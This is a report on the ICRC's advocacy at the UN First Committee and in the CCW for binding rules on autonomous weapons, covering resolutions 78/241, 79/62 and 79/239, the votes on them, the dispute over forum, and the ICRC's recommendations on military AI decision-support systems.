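# The ICRC at the UN First Committee on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2024–2025

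## What the ICRC asks for, and where it asks, up to mid-2024

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral humanitarian organisation based in Geneva and founded in 1863. Through the Geneva Conventions, states have given it a mandate to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict. It also promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought. Three principles of IHL recur in the debate on autonomous weapons. Distinction obliges armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precautions in attack oblige commanders to verify targets, choose means that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

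The ICRC had a part in the treaties on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. At the United Nations, however, it has only observer status, which the General Assembly gave it in 1990. It can speak, but only states can submit resolutions or vote on them.

### The First Committee and the CCW

The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. All 193 member states sit on it, and it meets every October. It adopts draft resolutions by majority, and the full Assembly votes on them again, usually in December. No state has a veto, but the resolutions cannot oblige states to give up a weapon. They can request a report, convene a meeting or open treaty negotiations, as the Assembly did for the nuclear ban treaty in 2016.

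The other forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject. In November 2023 they gave the GGE a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, and to report to the CCW's review conference in 2026.

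The choice between the two forums is disputed. Stop Killer Robots (2023), a campaign coalition, complained that a small number of states had blocked progress in the talks. Russia regards the GGE as the only proper place for them. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the Russian delegate argued that all the key military states take part in the GGE and that it balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The United States also opposed any parallel process. The ICRC has supported work in both forums.

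### The proposal of 2021

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011. From 2015 it asked states for internationally agreed limits, but left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it said the limits should be law. In its position and background paper of that date, the ICRC (2021) defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention.

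A person activates or launches the weapon, and its sensors then take readings from the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature. When the readings match a stored "target profile", the weapon strikes. The user does not choose, and may never know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence, and a landmine meets it in a crude form. A drone that flies itself but waits for a person to pick the target does not meet it, and neither does software that only advises people on whom to attack.

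For weapons that do meet the definition, the ICRC recommended binding rules in two tiers:

- a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a prohibition on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons;
- for all the others, restrictions on the types of target, on the duration, geographical area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with requirements for human supervision and for timely intervention and deactivation.

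The ban on unpredictable weapons rests mainly on an existing rule, so a treaty would largely spell out what the ICRC believes is already law. Customary IHL prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. A commander who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike can do neither. Nor can anyone explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person, which makes it harder to hold its users responsible.

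The ICRC goes further on weapons aimed at people. Civilians are protected from attack unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers are protected if they are wounded or surrendering. Whether someone meets these conditions depends on context and can change within seconds. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), in which the ICRC later explained its reasoning more fully, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief stays protected if the motive is private gain, but loses protection for as long as the participation lasts if the motive is to help the enemy. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it. The ICRC believes that no target profile can capture the full range of such signals.

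Still, it says only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, not that every possible use is already illegal. It relies on an ethical argument for much of the rest of its case. A person deciding whether to kill can hold back even where the law would permit killing. A machine process removes that possibility, along with the moral responsibility of the person using force, and reduces the person targeted to sensor data. The ICRC's precedent is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which left anti-vehicle mines legal.

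The restrictions on the remaining weapons deal with the gap between activation and strike. At the moment of activation, a commander has to judge the lawfulness of every strike that might follow. That is feasible only if there are few possible outcomes:

- **Target type.** A tank, a military radar or a warship is a military objective by nature and will probably still be one an hour later. A hotel housing troops or a requisitioned truck is a military objective only while the military use lasts, and an identical truck may be carrying fleeing civilians.
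- **Duration, area and scale.** The longer a weapon operates, the more ground it covers and the more strikes it can make, the likelier it is that circumstances will overtake the commander's judgement.
- **Situation of use.** Keeping the weapon away from civilians reduces both mistaken strikes and incidental harm. It also answers the ethical worry about people dying through a machine process that was never aimed at them.
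- **Human supervision.** The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack means little if nobody can see what is happening or switch the weapon off.

### Three weapons under the proposal

A ship's gun set to detect incoming missiles and fire on them automatically is an autonomous weapon, since no one picks the individual missile. The proposal would still allow it, subject to the restrictions, because its function is well understood, its targets are military objects with nobody aboard, and the crew can monitor it and shut it down. It would probably already satisfy the restrictions if used briefly on the open sea, far from civilian traffic, but probably not if left on automatic beside a busy civilian airport.

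The proposal bans a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, if its sensor profile matches human beings. Better sensors would not change this, because the objection is to the kind of target as well as to the error rate. The same drone moves into the restricted group if its profile matches only military radars. If an operator selects each target, it falls outside the definition.

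The last case is a weapon that attacks only tanks but keeps learning in the field. Its targets are acceptable, but the ICRC's proposal would ban it as unpredictable. Its behaviour may change after the attack has begun, so neither the lawyers who reviewed it nor the commander who launched it can say what will trigger a strike.

A system whose software is trained on data before use and then stays fixed is harder to classify. The 2021 text contains no ban on machine learning itself; the test is whether users can understand, predict and explain the system's effects. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, anticipated this difficulty when he told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably be guided by the ICRC, and that if its recommendations gained support, the debate would turn to what "unpredictable" means.

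### The joint appeal, and the view that existing law is enough

On 5 October 2023, as that year's First Committee session was getting under way, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric issued a joint appeal. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they asked world leaders to launch negotiations on a legally binding instrument and conclude them by 2026, but did not name a forum. The appeal followed the 2021 proposal in substance, but its language on machine learning was sharper. They called letting machine-learning algorithms control autonomous weapons "an unacceptably dangerous proposition".

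IHL restricts the use of all weapons, including autonomous ones. They argued that a treaty was still needed because, without a specific agreement, "States can hold different views about how these general rules apply".

The meaning of "attack" matters because most of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks. The ICRC acknowledges that views diverge on whether a weapon that can strike ten times after a single activation carries out one attack or ten, and on whether an attack begins when a person activates the weapon or when something triggers it. It considers each engagement a separate attack that begins at activation, so the commander must assess every one in advance. A state that treats the whole deployment as one attack could require less of its commanders.

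Several governments do not accept that this calls for a treaty. Guterres summarised states' 2024 submissions in the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88, 2024). Some states considered existing IHL sufficient. Others wanted a shared understanding of how it applies before anyone pursued a new instrument, or thought that norms and standards for responsible use were the best way forward. The summary does not identify these states, but the UN General Assembly's record of the November 2023 debate shows Russia and the United States expressing similar views. Russia held that IHL applies in full and needs no updating, and opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. The United States said the time was not right to negotiate a treaty. It preferred the draft articles it had submitted to the GGE with six allies, which set out how existing principles apply, and said this work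 had to come first.

The American position is the harder one for the ICRC to answer, because the ICRC also wants the law clarified. They disagree on whether clarification is enough and whether it should be binding. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, dated 19 March 2024, agreed that existing law already constrains these weapons and prohibits some of them. It maintained that the law does "not hold all the answers" to the humanitarian and ethical questions, and that only binding rules offer legal certainty and stability. The ICRC feared that without such rules, new practices could weaken the protections people now have. It regards guidance and policy standards as useful additions to a treaty.

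Many states conduct legal reviews of new weapons, but these reviews do not close the gap either. According to the United Nations summary, no provision governs how states should carry them out or requires them to publish the results.

Russia and the ICRC also disagree about whether autonomy helps civilians. Russia argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators by reducing the likelihood of error. The ICRC had answered this argument in 2021. It wrote that the proper comparison is between people using weapons on targets they choose and people using weapons on targets they do not specifically choose, and that the second makes every existing difficulty worse. The ICRC reasoned from how the weapons function, and neither side produced casualty data to settle the dispute.

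The submissions tend to support the ICRC's narrower point that states read the law differently. Many states stressed the importance of human control over the use of force, while another view was that a focus on "meaningful human control" was not useful. It is less certain that a treaty would resolve such differences, since it would bind only the states that joined. The ICRC concedes that anti-personnel mines have been harder to eliminate because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their adversaries do. One reason it wants a treaty soon is that states agreed to its preferred models, the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, before armies had fielded the weapons.

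### Resolution 78/241 and the replies to it

On 1 November 2023 the First Committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, tabled by Austria, by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye were among those abstaining. On 22 December the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's voting record lists 26 states as not voting, ten more than in committee, so the lower total does not suggest that states had turned against the text.

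The majority was so large partly because the text makes few demands. Resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), does not call for a treaty or mention 2026. It affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons, stresses the "urgent need" to address the concerns they raise, "in particular through" the GGE, and requests that the Secretary-General collect views and report back. The United States could vote for it while opposing treaty negotiations. The ICRC's practical gain was a paragraph inviting its views, along with those of civil society, scientists and industry. Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against that paragraph.

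The ICRC used the invitation to turn its proposal into suggested treaty wording. Its text would extend the two prohibitions to development, production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. The ban on anti-personnel systems would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The rules would also bind non-state armed groups fighting on a party's territory. Weapons that users cannot deactivate in time would need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup. Verification provisions could be left until later, since many existing weapons bans have none.

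The ICRC's 2021 position had suggested limiting the permitted weapons to situations where civilians are not present. The 2024 draft was looser. It called for limits on place, time and situation "including to avoid concentrations of civilians", which would allow use where a few civilians are present. The ICRC's later position paper returned to the stricter wording.

Guterres's report, dated 1 July 2024, gives a rough idea of how much of the ICRC's proposal states supported. According to the United Nations summary, "many" states favoured a two-tier approach. The version it describes would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with international law, which are already unlawful to use, and regulate the rest. Only "several" states called for a ban on systems designed to target humans directly, the part of the ICRC's proposal that would add most to existing law.

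Guterres went well beyond that summary in his own conclusions, repeating the call for a treaty by 2026 and describing the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line that must not be crossed. He urged the CCW's parties to fulfil the GGE's mandate as soon as possible and encouraged the General Assembly to keep the subject on its agenda. He added that states could consider holding informal consultations on the matters in the report.

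## The second resolution and the New York consultations, October 2024 to May 2025

Guterres's suggestion of informal consultations needed a General Assembly decision, and the First Committee took it up in October 2024. The ICRC supported the suggestion in the committee one day before the date on the draft resolution.

### The ICRC's statement of 17 October 2024

Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms and conduct of hostilities unit in the ICRC's legal division, spoke in the committee's general debate. His speech, *Let us remember that disarmament saves lives, curbs arms race* (ICRC, 2024), covered subjects from the bombing of cities to nuclear disarmament and included five paragraphs on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the ICRC spoke again in the committee's thematic debates later that month.

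Gisel repeated the joint appeal for a binding instrument by 2026 and the two-tier proposal behind it. He supported Guterres's call for the GGE to finish its work as soon as possible, and urged states to develop the "rolling text", the GGE Chair's successive drafts of the elements of an instrument, into the basis of a treaty. He also endorsed informal consultations in New York, saying states should use "every available avenue". He argued that the General Assembly, with its almost universal membership and wide remit, "can support and accelerate the work of the GGE", partly by discussing matters the GGE had not concentrated on.

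This position is practical for an organisation that wants a result by a fixed date, but it leaves open which of the two forums should negotiate the treaty if their work diverges.

Gisel "warmly" welcomed resolution 78/241 and Guterres's report, but did not name the new draft, L.77, which the United Nations catalogue dates to 18 October. Delegations already knew a text was coming, because the UN's *Briefing on the First Committee Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) had taken place in Geneva on 26 September. Gisel in effect supported the draft's main idea when he endorsed consultations.

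Elsewhere in the speech, Gisel described problems facing the kind of treaty the ICRC was asking for. The use of cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines was rising, few new states were joining the conventions that ban them, and Lithuania had decided to leave the cluster munitions convention. He took this as a reason to defend the existing bans, but a sceptical government could equally take it as a sign that states under military pressure will not keep to such bans.

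### What resolution 79/62 decided

Austria introduced L.77 with 15 co-sponsors, none of them a major military power, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/62. These are the paragraphs that matter most in the United Nations text:

- **Paragraph 4** calls on the GGE to fulfil its 2023 mandate as soon as possible, "preferably by the end of 2025".
- **Paragraph 7** convenes open informal consultations in 2025 to consider the Secretary-General's report. They are to support the GGE's mandate, and may take up aspects of the report that the GGE has not discussed in detail.
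- **Paragraph 8** invites the GGE's Chair to come and brief member states.
- **Paragraph 9** sets the length at two days and the place as New York, and opens the meeting to the full participation of all states, the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and industry.
- **Paragraphs 10 and 11** ask the Secretary-General to facilitate the meeting, and ask that it follow a GGE session if possible.

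Paragraph 12 adds the subject to the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, in 2025.

The date in paragraph 4 put no new pressure on the GGE, because the Assembly was repeating a target that the group already had. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the group, explained in his briefing to the consultations that the CCW's parties had themselves asked for the work to be complete, preferably before the end of 2025.

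The resolution contains no mandate to negotiate. In the preamble, the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's "repeated calls" for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. It does not endorse those calls, give the 2026 date or mention that the ICRC had made the same appeal. The resolution also does not mention the rolling text or include either of the two bans the ICRC proposed. On this point it only reaffirms the existing rule that states must not use any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL.

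The Assembly also described states' submissions to Guterres more cautiously than the ICRC did. Gisel found "broad support for the development of new international law" in them, while the Assembly recorded in paragraph 2 a broadly shared view that the international community should address the concerns urgently, in particular through the GGE.

Human Rights Watch (2024) attributed the missing mandate to vigorous opposition from a small number of states, "notably the United States". Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) likewise blamed a few highly militarised states, which it did not name, for demanding changes that narrowed the draft. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, so the two accounts are not independent. But the sponsors had evidently wanted more too. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024)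 reported that Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian Foreign Ministry's disarmament director and a central figure in the drafting, regretted that the final text allowed only two days and had no clearer focus on regulation.

### The votes

The committee approved L.77 on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the UN's *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. The full Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and the same three states opposed it.

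According to the United Nations roll call, China, India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Ukraine abstained in the December vote. So did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, all NATO members on the alliance's eastern side. The other abstainers were Fiji, Nicaragua and Syria. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted in favour. India, which had voted against the first resolution in committee, now abstained, while Mali and Niger went from opposing to supporting.

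Russia and Israel had asked for votes on the whole text, on individual paragraphs or on both. These paragraph votes are more informative than the totals. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a record kept by a disarmament group that monitors the committee, gives the following results, in the order for, against and abstaining:

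| Part of the text | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution as a whole | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| Preamble, noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135–2–19 | 138–1–20 |
| Paragraph 6, on the need for a comprehensive approach | 148–0–8 | 152–0–9 |
| Paragraph 7, convening the consultations | 133–3–19 | 136–2–20 |
| Paragraph 9, on their length, place and participants | 131–4–20 | 134–3–21 |
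| Paragraph 12, returning the subject to the agenda | 144–2–9 | 150–2–8 |

Fewer delegations take part in paragraph votes, so paragraph 7, which convened the consultations, is best compared with the uncontroversial paragraph 6. Paragraph 7 had about 15 fewer supporters in each round and more than twice as many abstentions. The reference to the Secretary-General's call for a treaty was about as divisive. No delegation requested a separate vote on paragraph 4, which called on the GGE to finish its work. Some of the states that accepted the resolution probably withheld support from the consultations, its one substantial decision, and a text with a negotiating mandate would surely have lost more of them.

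### The dispute over forum

Russia voted against paragraphs 7 to 12 and against four paragraphs of the preamble. Its delegate said in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that the sponsors aimed to undermine the GGE by opening a parallel track in New York "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity". Russia argued that the GGE already covered every relevant issue and was open to states outside the CCW, and that extra consultations would add nothing and could hinder the group's search for consensus.

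India abstained on the resolution and made a milder version of the argument, saying that parallel processes duplicate effort and resources (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2024). It also voted against the paragraph affirming that human rights law and international criminal law apply to autonomous weapons, because it did not think those subjects belonged in the First Committee.

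Little in the resolution supports the charge that it undermines the GGE. The Assembly encouraged every member state to take part in the group and to join the CCW. It invited the group's Chair to the New York consultations and asked for them to follow one of the group's sessions. The consultations were limited to two days and had no power to make decisions. Russia's objection to "artificial deadlines" does not apply to this text either, since the only deadline in it comes from a mandate that the CCW's parties adopted by consensus.

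Russia had a stronger argument about where the resolution might lead. Paragraph 12 guaranteed another debate, and the preamble reaffirmed the Assembly's role in international peace and security. Some supporters hoped to go further. Kmentt wanted to build momentum for regulation in the Assembly as well as in Geneva, and Human Rights Watch urged governments to attend "with the goal of adopting a legally binding treaty". The Assembly would have had to pass another resolution to act on these hopes, however.

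The claim that the GGE covers everything is weaker, because the group's own Chair contradicted it. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Chair, in den Bosch, told the May meeting that outside initiatives raise topics the GGE does not discuss, or discusses only briefly. He attributed this to the group's narrow mandate, the urgency of its work and its few meeting days. Russia had a stronger case when it complained that the resolution switches between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". The resolution does use both terms, and the GGE had been arguing about whether to separate lethal from non-lethal systems.

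Gisel had said that the Assembly could both support and accelerate the GGE's work. Paragraph 7 of the resolution comes close to stating the first claim, and it resembles his own description of what New York could add. There is little support for the second claim, because nothing in the resolution changes the CCW's consensus rule. Any acceleration would have to come from political embarrassment or from fear that the Assembly would start negotiations if the GGE failed. Russia objected to something close to that second possibility. The ICRC presented the two forums as complementary, but the Assembly could speed up the GGE mainly by becoming a credible alternative to it.

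The other difficulty for the ICRC is participation. In den Bosch noted that the CCW has 128 parties, including all the major military powers. He preferred a slower consensus to a quick result with "limited support among the military significant states". The Assembly can outvote those states, but it cannot make them join a treaty. Human Rights Watch argued that India, Israel, Russia and the United States had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals to negotiate. If so, the case for waiting for consensus is weaker, because it depends on all states trying to reach agreement.

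### The consultations of 12–13 May 2025

The informal consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025, after the GGE's March session, as the resolution had asked. Ninety-six states took part, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*. The first day opened with high-level speeches, a briefing by in den Bosch and an introduction to the Secretary-General's report, followed by sessions on legal and humanitarian questions. Delegates spent the second day on security, technology, ethics and regional initiatives.

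ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric sent a video message of about three minutes, which the ICRC published as *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025). She thanked the GGE's Chair and called the rolling text "a sound basis for negotiations". She warned that time for effective rules was running out because the weapons would soon be in widespread use. She said states should think about how to start negotiations "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings", and, like Gisel, did not choose a forum.

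Spoljaric then asked what the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state actors would mean for security and human rights, and what the risks are if police use them. These questions had received less attention in Geneva. IHL applies only in armed conflict, while human rights law governs ordinary policing and permits lethal force in far fewer situations. A treaty that dealt only with the conduct of war would therefore not cover police use. Spoljaric said the challenge was to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands "whatever the context", which is broader than the ICRC's 2021 case for rules on weapons in war, but she did not propose any rule for policing.

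Sources differ on whether Spoljaric repeated the 2026 deadline. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2025) both reported that she and Guterres did. However, the published text of her message contains no year, and the ICRC archive prints the same words beside its entry for the recording. Guterres did restate the deadline, as Wolf (2025) reported for Fox News in *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. Unless Spoljaric departed from the printed text, the two organisations probably merged her message with his. The mistake would be a small one, since she did recall the joint appeal, which contains the date. The omission is not a sign that the ICRC had given up on 2026, since she ended by saying there was no more time to lose.

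Brady Mabe of the ICRC and Nathalie Weizmann of the UN's humanitarian coordination office gave the two opening briefings in the humanitarian session that afternoon. Stop Killer Robots and Reaching Critical Will both wrote accounts of the meeting, but neither described what Mabe said.

In den Bosch's briefing gives a better idea of how far the ICRC's proposals had advanced in Geneva. He described the rolling text as his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like. Its five parts covered a working characterisation of the weapons, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and accountability. The text contained much of the ICRC's second tier in some form: limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and scale, and mechanisms for self-destruction or self-deactivation. He did not mention a ban on weapons aimed at people.

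Delegations still disagreed about how much human involvement the law requires. In den Bosch asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box has intervened, and answered "probably not". His latest draft proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase he expected to cause further debate. He also said a binding treaty, which Guterres and Spoljaric wanted, went beyond the GGE's current mandate.

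### What states said in New York

Most of the states that spoke wanted a legally binding instrument, according to *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS* (Acheson, 2025), an editorial for Reaching Critical Will. Ray Acheson, who favours a ban, writes in one place that "several" participants wanted a ban on weapons that target people, and in another that "most" did. "Several" fits better with the Secretary-General's 2024 report, in which only several states had asked for one.

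Supporters of a treaty argued mainly that it was urgent. Costa Rica warned that the opportunity for preventive rules was closing faster than diplomacy was moving, and Egypt asked whether the GGE was chasing a moving target with an outdated mandate. Brazil complained that states now use consensus to veto substance and even agendas. Malawi warned that algorithms in these weapons could drive killing based on skin colour, gender or race, a subject that had received little time in Geneva. A speaker from the UN's disarmament research institute thought more inclusive datasets could reduce such bias. Acheson objected that this would give armies and police even more data about people who had not consented.

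Acheson reported that Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States opposed any parallel process and that a few delegations held that faithful implementation of IHL was enough. Opposition from a group that included many of the ICRC's usual supporters was more awkward for it. Speaking for 21 states, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, Australia said that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards" and that the GGE had the best chance of an outcome every state could accept (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025).

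Sixteen of the 21 had voted for resolution 79/62, and the other five were the eastern NATO members that had abstained. The statement did not reject a treaty. It presented the New York meeting as a way to inform other countries about the GGE and encourage them to join the CCW, and it quoted the resolution's wording about supporting the GGE's mandate. That wording had made the resolution acceptable to these governments, and they now used it to argue against taking the resolution any further.

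The list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) suggests another limit. China, India, Israel and the United States spoke only in the discussion that followed the GGE Chair's briefing, which was about the GGE itself. Russia spoke then and also in the legal session. None of the five spoke in the sessions on humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, which were the main reason for meeting in New York. The consultations gave a hearing to countries with little voice in Geneva, but the ICRC needed the leading military powers to answer Spoljaric's questions.

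The consultations produced no agreed document, and the Assembly had not asked for one. The meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, has statements and closing remarks but no report or summary of conclusions. Amnesty International urged states to use the Assembly's next session to open negotiations in 2026. Stop Killer Robots asked for another meeting in New York and a more ambitious resolution that would make a treaty its goal.

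## Military AI beyond autonomous weapons: resolution 79/239 and the ICRC's recommendations

The treaty on autonomous weapons that states discussed in New York would not cover AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), which analyse data to advise people on military decisions. These systems may combine satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and mobile phone signals to produce an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation. Armed forces can use them to choose targets, decide whom to detain, move troops or plan maintenance. The ICRC wants limits on AI-DSS too, but has not asked for a treaty on them.

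### How a human decision becomes nominal

Suppose a headquarters uses software to search phone records and drone footage for signs of enemy fighters. The software scores each suspect building and lists the highest scores first. An officer sees an address, a photograph and a score, and approves or rejects each strike within 20 seconds. At that pace, the officer reviews 180 buildings an hour.

This is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves every target and knows where the strike will land. But the officer must still apply the IHL rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to each building. Nobody can do that in 20 seconds, so in effect the ranking determines the targets. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of 11 April 2025 calls a person in this position a "human rubber stamp".

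Laurent Gisel had described the underlying risks to the First Committee in the ICRC's statement of 17 October 2024. One is that people find it hard to predict an AI system's output or explain it. The officer in the example may see a score of 94 and be unable to find out whether it reflects weapons deliveries or just many young men coming and going.

Conflict zones also lack good data. The ICRC added in 2025 that training data can lose their value soon after the fighting starts, because adversaries deceive one another and keep changing their tactics. Where several systems feed into one decision, an error in one of them can spread through the whole planning process. For example, a phone wrongly linked to a fighter could raise the score of every building its owner visits.

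Gisel's third concern was automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information casts doubt on it. The ICRC considers this bias particularly strong under stress, so giving the officer more time would help but might not be enough.

The ICRC based these warnings on expert consultations and commissioned research. It explained how an approval can become a formality, but did not say how often this happens and gave no error rates from actual operations.

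### Possible benefits for civilians

In its 2025 submission the ICRC acknowledged that AI-DSS may help avoid or reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use them properly. Gisel had not mentioned any benefits of these systems in 2024. Some forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, and commanders treat the estimate as one source of information among others. AI could also collect public information about where civilians are, help planners choose a less destructive weapon, or alert troops to a protective emblem such as the red cross.

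The ICRC repeated the point in its October 2025 working paper for the First Committee, *United Nations General Assembly First Committee on Disarmament and International Security*. It also strengthened its warning from 2024, when it had said that using AI-DSS "may create" additional risks for civilians, by writing that AI-DSS "create" them. The new paper does not include Gisel's request for a "precautionary approach" to military AI.

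The United States predicted in its 2025 *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* that secure and robust AI "will reduce unintentional harm during conflict" by giving commanders a better picture of the situation. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, Mexico urged states to avoid a narrative of benefits altogether because it thought talk of efficiency encouraged more efficient militarisation. The ICRC's conditional view is easier to defend than either. Civilians gain if commanders use a better casualty estimate to choose a smaller bomb, but they may lose if commanders use the time saved to attack more targets.

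### Why the ICRC wants a treaty only on the weapons

The difference follows from the ICRC's view that IHL puts its duties on people and not on machines. The ICRC wants a treaty to address the problem that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target. The officer with the ranked list does know the target and must verify it under existing law. That officer lacks time, information and training, which armed forces can supply without a new treaty.

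Military AI is also too varied for a single set of rules, ranging from software that predicts when a truck will break down to software that recommends whom to imprison. The ICRC therefore wrote that the form and content of any measures may vary with the use, and encouraged states to begin with the uses that pose the greatest risks to people. It left open the possibility of adding legal instruments, operational guidance or policy measures where existing rules prove insufficient.

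The two cases this division separates can be very similar. An army could cut the officer's approval time from 20 seconds to five and probably remain outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, unless the treaty defined human intervention strictly. The ICRC partly addresses this by saying that an AI-DSS must not produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that target people autonomously. The officer's hurried approvals would still be subject only to existing law and non-binding recommendations.

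### What resolution 79/239 decided

The General Assembly first considered military AI in 2024. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, states had previously discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had each hosted a summit on "responsible" military AI, tabled the draft of resolution 79/239, and more than 60 delegations co-sponsored it.

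In the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), the main paragraphs are these:

- **Paragraph 1** affirms that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies at every stage in the life of a military AI system.
- **Paragraphs 2 to 5** encourage states to address the opportunities and challenges, keep assessing them and hold exchanges, including within the UN.
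- **Paragraph 6** calls for voluntary help to developing countries.
- **Paragraph 7** requests a report from the Secretary-General on states' views and on existing and proposed norms, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems".
- **Paragraph 8** extends the invitation to the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry.

The resolution contains no prohibition and no call for a treaty. It mentions human judgement and control over the use of force only in the preamble, as an example of the safeguards states need.

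The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to its record. The United States voted in favour.

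The ICRC later described the resolution and the report that followed as "important steps forward". It particularly welcomed states' support for using military AI only in compliance with existing law. In its submission, it also praised the Assembly for clearly recognising the need for a human-centric approach. That was a generous reading, because the resolution uses the word "human-centric" only once, in a list in the preamble of what responsible AI includes.

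The ICRC also went beyond the limit in paragraph 7 by devoting part of its submission to autonomous weapons. It repeated its call for a treaty and argued that leaving these weapons out of the wider discussion could create gaps in the rules. The submission also covered cyber operations, in which AI tools may find and exploit software flaws without human direction. The ICRC asked states to consider whether existing law offers enough protection in such operations or whether they need additional limits.

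### The 16 recommendations

The annex to the submission contains 16 preliminary recommendations on AI-DSS, addressed to people who build or use these systems. The ICRC's working paper summarises them under eight headings. The table lists each recommendation under the heading it fits best, although several belong under more than one.

| Heading | Recommendations | What the ICRC asks for |
|---|---|---|
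| Human control and judgement | 1 | Software that supports human decisions affecting life, liberty and dignity, and does not displace them |
| System design | 2, 3, 4, 8 | Outputs that users can challenge; reliable data that represent the local population; measures against bias; tools built to protect civilians |
| Testing and validation | 5, 6 | Trials with realistic enemy deception and civilian behaviour; new tests when the system or its use changes |
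| Legal reviews | 7 | Reviews that cover both the software and the habits of its users |
| Operational constraints | 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15 | Limits on the tasks; no link to autonomous anti-personnel weapons; suitable doctrine; cross-checking; direct contact with detainees; time to deliberate |
| User training | 12 | Instruction on how the system works, where it fails and how automation bias arises |
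| After-action reviews | 16 | Checks on how system and users performed; suspension of faulty systems until developers have fixed them |
| Accountability | None of its own | Commanders and combatants remain accountable for judging whether attacks are lawful |

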